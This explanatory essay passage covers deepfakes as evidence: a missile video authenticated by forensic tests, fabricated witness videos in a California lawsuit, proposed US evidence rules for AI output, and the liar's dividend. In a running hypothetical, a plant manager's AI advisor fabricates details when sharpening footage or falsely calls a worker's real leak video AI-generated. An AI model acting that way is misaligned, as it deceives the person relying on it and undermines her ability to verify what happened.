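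Viewers could find out in three ways that the image was unreliable. Anyone could notice the missing head. Gemini found Google's SynthID watermark, which showed that Google's AI had created or edited the picture, but not which details it had made up. Only the other videos, which were independent of the altered image, could show what was in Pretti's hand. An AI advisor that sharpened dark footage of a leaking tank might likewise fill in dry concrete where there was liquid, and the plant manager would have no bystander's video to compare it with.

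### A missile over a school

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports that a Tomahawk cruise missile killed more than 150 people there, most of them children. President Trump initially suggested that another country might have fired it. Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American.

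By then viewers had good reason to distrust war footage. *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (Dale, 2026) describes AI fakes that drew tens of millions of views in less than two weeks. One video, supposedly from security cameras at Iranian military sites, combined three clips that appear to be AI-generated with a real one from the previous year.

Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, received the school video for checking. At first he suspected a fake, as Respekt's *Přední světový odborník na deepfake už nevěří vlastním očím* (2026) recounts. The Romanian outlet Gândul's *Avertismentul unui expert mondial în demascarea deepfake-urilor* describes what he then tested:

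- The picture shook as it would if a bystander were holding a phone.
- The shadows fitted the geometry of the scene.
- The sound of the explosion came after the impact, by a delay that suited the distance.
- The missile kept a steady speed and direction from frame to frame.
- Its length worked out at about 18 feet, which is right for the weapon it appeared to be.
- A database of millions of images placed the scene on a street in Minab, a few dozen metres from a primary school.

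Some of these tests use simple physics. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so at a distance of 170 metres the bang should arrive half a second after the impact, which is 15 frames in a video with 30 frames a second. The analyst can calculate the missile's length from its size in pixels and its distance from the camera, so a 10% error in the distance causes a 10% error in the length.

Farid watched the video at least 100 times and went over his calculations with other specialists. While he was still working, it reached at least 1.1 million views. All the evidence suggested the recording was genuine, but he wrote only that they had found no convincing evidence of fakery or manipulation. A real video has no feature that proves it real. Haniotika Nea's *Deepfakes παντού* notes that a lack of signs of forgery does not prove authenticity either, since a good enough forgery would have none.

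Most of his tests used only the file, so a forger who modelled the scene carefully could pass them. Matching the street was a stronger check because the comparison pictures existed independently of the video, but it would not rule out a forger who filmed the real street and added a missile. No test of the video could establish who fired the missile. Trump argued that the Tomahawk was "very generic" and that other countries bought it too, so his suggestion did not require anyone to call the footage fake.

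### Invented testimony in a California court

In March 2025 Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who were suing the property company Cushman & Wakefield without a lawyer, asked a California court to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the speaker in the videos they submitted as testimony had a flat voice and little expression, that her mouth did not match her words, and that the footage looped.

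Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared two of these videos with a third that seemed to show the same witness, Geri Haas, in real life. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her finding that the accent, pace, gestures and word choice were so different that they could not belong to one person. She also rejected a picture, supposedly from a Ring doorbell camera, that showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

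At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some witnesses were dead or that she could not reach them. The court demanded sworn answers. It also ordered the plaintiffs to hand over the files' metadata, and told the person who filmed the videos and the people in them to appear in person, according to Mondaq's *Altered States Of Evidence*.

One of the fake videos had metadata listing an iPhone 6 Plus as the recording device. Mendones accepted that the video involved AI but blamed Haas for supplying it. The judge did not believe this, because Apple's own AI features need a much newer phone. Berman, writing for the legal technology group EDRM, compares this to an earlier case in which an expert proved that a plaintiff's old iPhone could not have displayed an emoji in a supposed text message. The judge's argument is weaker than the expert's, because anybody can make a deepfake on another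 computer and attach an old phone's details. The judge herself suspected that someone had added metadata afterwards. The phone model therefore undermined the plaintiffs' story but did not establish how they had got the video.

In September 2025 she dismissed the case permanently. She had identified at least two exhibits as AI-generated and still suspected others, but the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them. She thought excluding only the proven fakes would not have been enough, because others might have gone undetected.

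Her visual comparison used only material from the plaintiffs, and it worked because the fakes were poor. The order for the witnesses to appear would have worked just as well against a perfect fake, because it did not rely on that material. Likewise, if a clip shows the night supervisor reporting that all is well, the manager can ask him to come to her office.

### Proposed rules for American courts

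US federal courts admit recordings on fairly weak evidence that they are genuine. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness who knows the scene is normally enough. The jury then decides whether to believe the video. A paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) argues that this system depends on an unstated assumption that the people involved can tell real from synthetic media well enough. That assumption looks doubtful for good fakes, because viewers in recent tests did only somewhat better than chance.

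A committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the evidence rules has been working on two additions. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the current drafts.

| | Draft Rule 707 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Output that everyone accepts is from AI, offered without an expert witness | An item that the other side says generative AI fabricated |
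| Who has to act first | The party offering the output | The party challenging the item, with evidence of fabrication |
| What the offering party must then show | Sufficient data and reliable methods, normally through an expert | That the item is more likely than not authentic |
| Example from the plant | The advisor's analysis of why the tank leaked | Footage of a dry floor on the night of the leak |

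Rule 707 would close a loophole. An expert who relies on AI must already show that the method is reliable, but a technician who only ran the program and doesn't know how it works might be able to present its output without showing this. Nobody can cross-examine the program. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that such evidence was already reaching courts, especially in criminal cases.

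Opponents of the rule argued either that there was no problem yet or that the wording covered too much. The version released for comment in August 2025 applied to "machine-generated" evidence, which the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out literally includes computer printouts. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice also found the rule too broad. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), the drafters changed the term to "artificial intelligence" and added a duty to warn the other side in advance.

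Some people also wanted the rule to always require an expert, while others thought good independent tests of a program could be enough. The revised draft normally requires an expert but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a low error rate in well-designed tests can be better evidence than testimony from an expert who can't explain how the program reached its answer.

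Draft Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes, would not let a party start an inquiry just by calling a video fake, because otherwise every video would need an expensive defence. If the party produced enough evidence of fabrication, the side offering the video would have to meet a higher standard of proof than usual. A witness who recognises the scene would normally no longer be enough, because the video may have fooled the witness too.

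Judges report few deepfakes, which is the main argument for waiting, but they can report only those that somebody noticed or challenged. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed (1.6%) reported a deepfake challenge, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), which is weak evidence of how many fakes got through. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that a fabrication can lead to an indictment without any ruling on whether it is authentic.

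Waiting is risky because the rulemaking procedure is slow. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. To reduce the delay for deepfakes, the committee plans to finish a draft of Rule 901(c) and keep it ready.

The committee heard from technology experts in Boston on 15 October. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta. Baker Botts describes panellists who struggled to distinguish AI from ordinary software. The committee appears split, and neither rule has been adopted.

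Neither draft would have helped much in the Mendones case. The judge raised the suspicion herself, while draft Rule 901(c) applies only if the other party challenges the evidence. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana doubts that a reliability rule for AI evidence would have stopped plaintiffs who had no lawyer. Rule 901(c) could also be hard on people who suspect a fake but have no access to the system that made it. If workers sued the plant over the leak, they would need evidence of fabrication before the court looked into the footage, and most of that evidence might be in the advisor's records.

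### What recordings do for other evidence

The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings matter most for their effect on what people tell one another. People believe most testimony without checking it. A recording can correct a false account, and speakers who know one may exist have a reason to be accurate even if nobody plays it. If audiences stop treating recordings as decisive, both effects weaken and ordinary testimony becomes less reliable.

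The Pretti case supports her description of what recordings do, because bystanders' videos contradicted officials' account of the shooting within days. The case gives less support to her fear that recordings are losing this role, because news organisations still relied on the real videos after the altered image had spread. Single cases can't show whether officials and witnesses have become more careless because they expect people to doubt recordings. Researchers would have to compare the accuracy of testimony over many years to find that out.

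The missile video closely fits Fallis's claim that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. The recording was genuine, but Farid initially suspected it because so many other videos were fake. His suspicion took this loss of information into account. The Arup employee failed to do this and trusted a video call as much as would have been reasonable ten years earlier.

Habgood-Coote, who thinks talk of an epistemic apocalypse is overdone, could point out that people settled these cases mostly through social practices. A company employee checked with head office, journalists compared videos with witnesses' accounts, and a judge used her powers to summon people and dismiss a case. He also complains that proposed solutions focus too much on technology, and no deepfake detector settled any of the four cases.

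However, these practices need people with time to carry them out. The California court lacked the resources to examine the remaining exhibits, and a million people had seen the missile video before Farid finished analyzing it. The practices also need independent sources. Several people filmed the shooting in Minneapolis, but if only the advisor's cameras recorded a leak at the plant at two in the morning, there would be no other recording to check theirs against. Habgood-Coote's reassurance therefore applies much less to the plant than to a public street.

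### The liar's dividend

Because convincing fakes exist, people can more easily deny something true. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2018). They pointed out that teaching the public about deepfakes makes false denials more believable.

Defendants have already argued that evidence against them might be AI-generated. Guy Reffitt's lawyer did so at his trial for his part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and the jury convicted Reffitt in 2022. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes a Canadian case, *R. v. Flett*, involving Snapchat videos of people waving a handgun. The accused wanted the court to exclude the videos unless somebody proved them real. The court refused because the accused had offered only the "spectre of AI", and because testimony confirmed that the people in the videos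 looked as the accused had when police arrested them. That testimony came from outside the videos, like the checks that exposed the Arup fraud.

US courts already have some protection against vague claims that evidence is fake. Furman's report cites a ruling that excluded a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. It also cites a New York decision that overturned a judgment after a defence lawyer claimed without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

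No judge can stop politicians' denials from reaching voters. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments on how well such denials work, with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician's scandal. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. One kind of response stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another tried to rally supporters against the opponents supposedly behind the story. For comparison, other participants saw an apology or no response.

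When people read about the scandal in text, the false denials raised support for the politician by about 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations. If support follows a bell curve, that would move a person in the middle to about the 57th or 58th percentile. The gain was modest but larger than that from apologising or staying silent, and it appeared among supporters of both parties. The denials mostly failed when people saw the scandal on video. In both formats, the denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

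Rini's account would predict this difference. Readers of a written report have to trust the journalist, so a denial leaves them weighing one person's word against another's, whereas viewers of a video have seen the politician for themselves. Her account would also predict that the difference will shrink as people learn how easily anyone can fake a video.

It may have shrunk already. A draft of the paper was public by August 2023, so the participants had not seen the video generators of the past two years. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment and the MIT study, people trusted genuine videos less after a warning about deepfakes or after watching AI-generated ones, which suggests that video has become easier to dismiss. Doubt can also hurt people who are telling the truth. In March 2026, many viewers thought a real video from the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was fake.

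However, none of this repeats the original test. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning came from researchers with no stake in the matter before people saw the video, whereas a politician's denial comes afterwards from someone who has an obvious motive to lie and about whom voters usually already have opinions. A proper repetition would present the same scandal as text to some people and as video to others, add the same denial, and compare the results with those from before 2023. Until someone does this, it is uncertain whether video is still much harder to dismiss than text.

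The manager's advisor could exploit this dividend too. If a worker on the night shift films the leak on a phone and sends her the clip, the advisor can tell her that it looks AI-generated, without forging anything. She can't disprove this by watching the clip again. She could apply the principle behind draft Rule 901(c) and disregard the claim unless the advisor gives her evidence she can check elsewhere. She could also phone the worker or send someone else to look at the floor.
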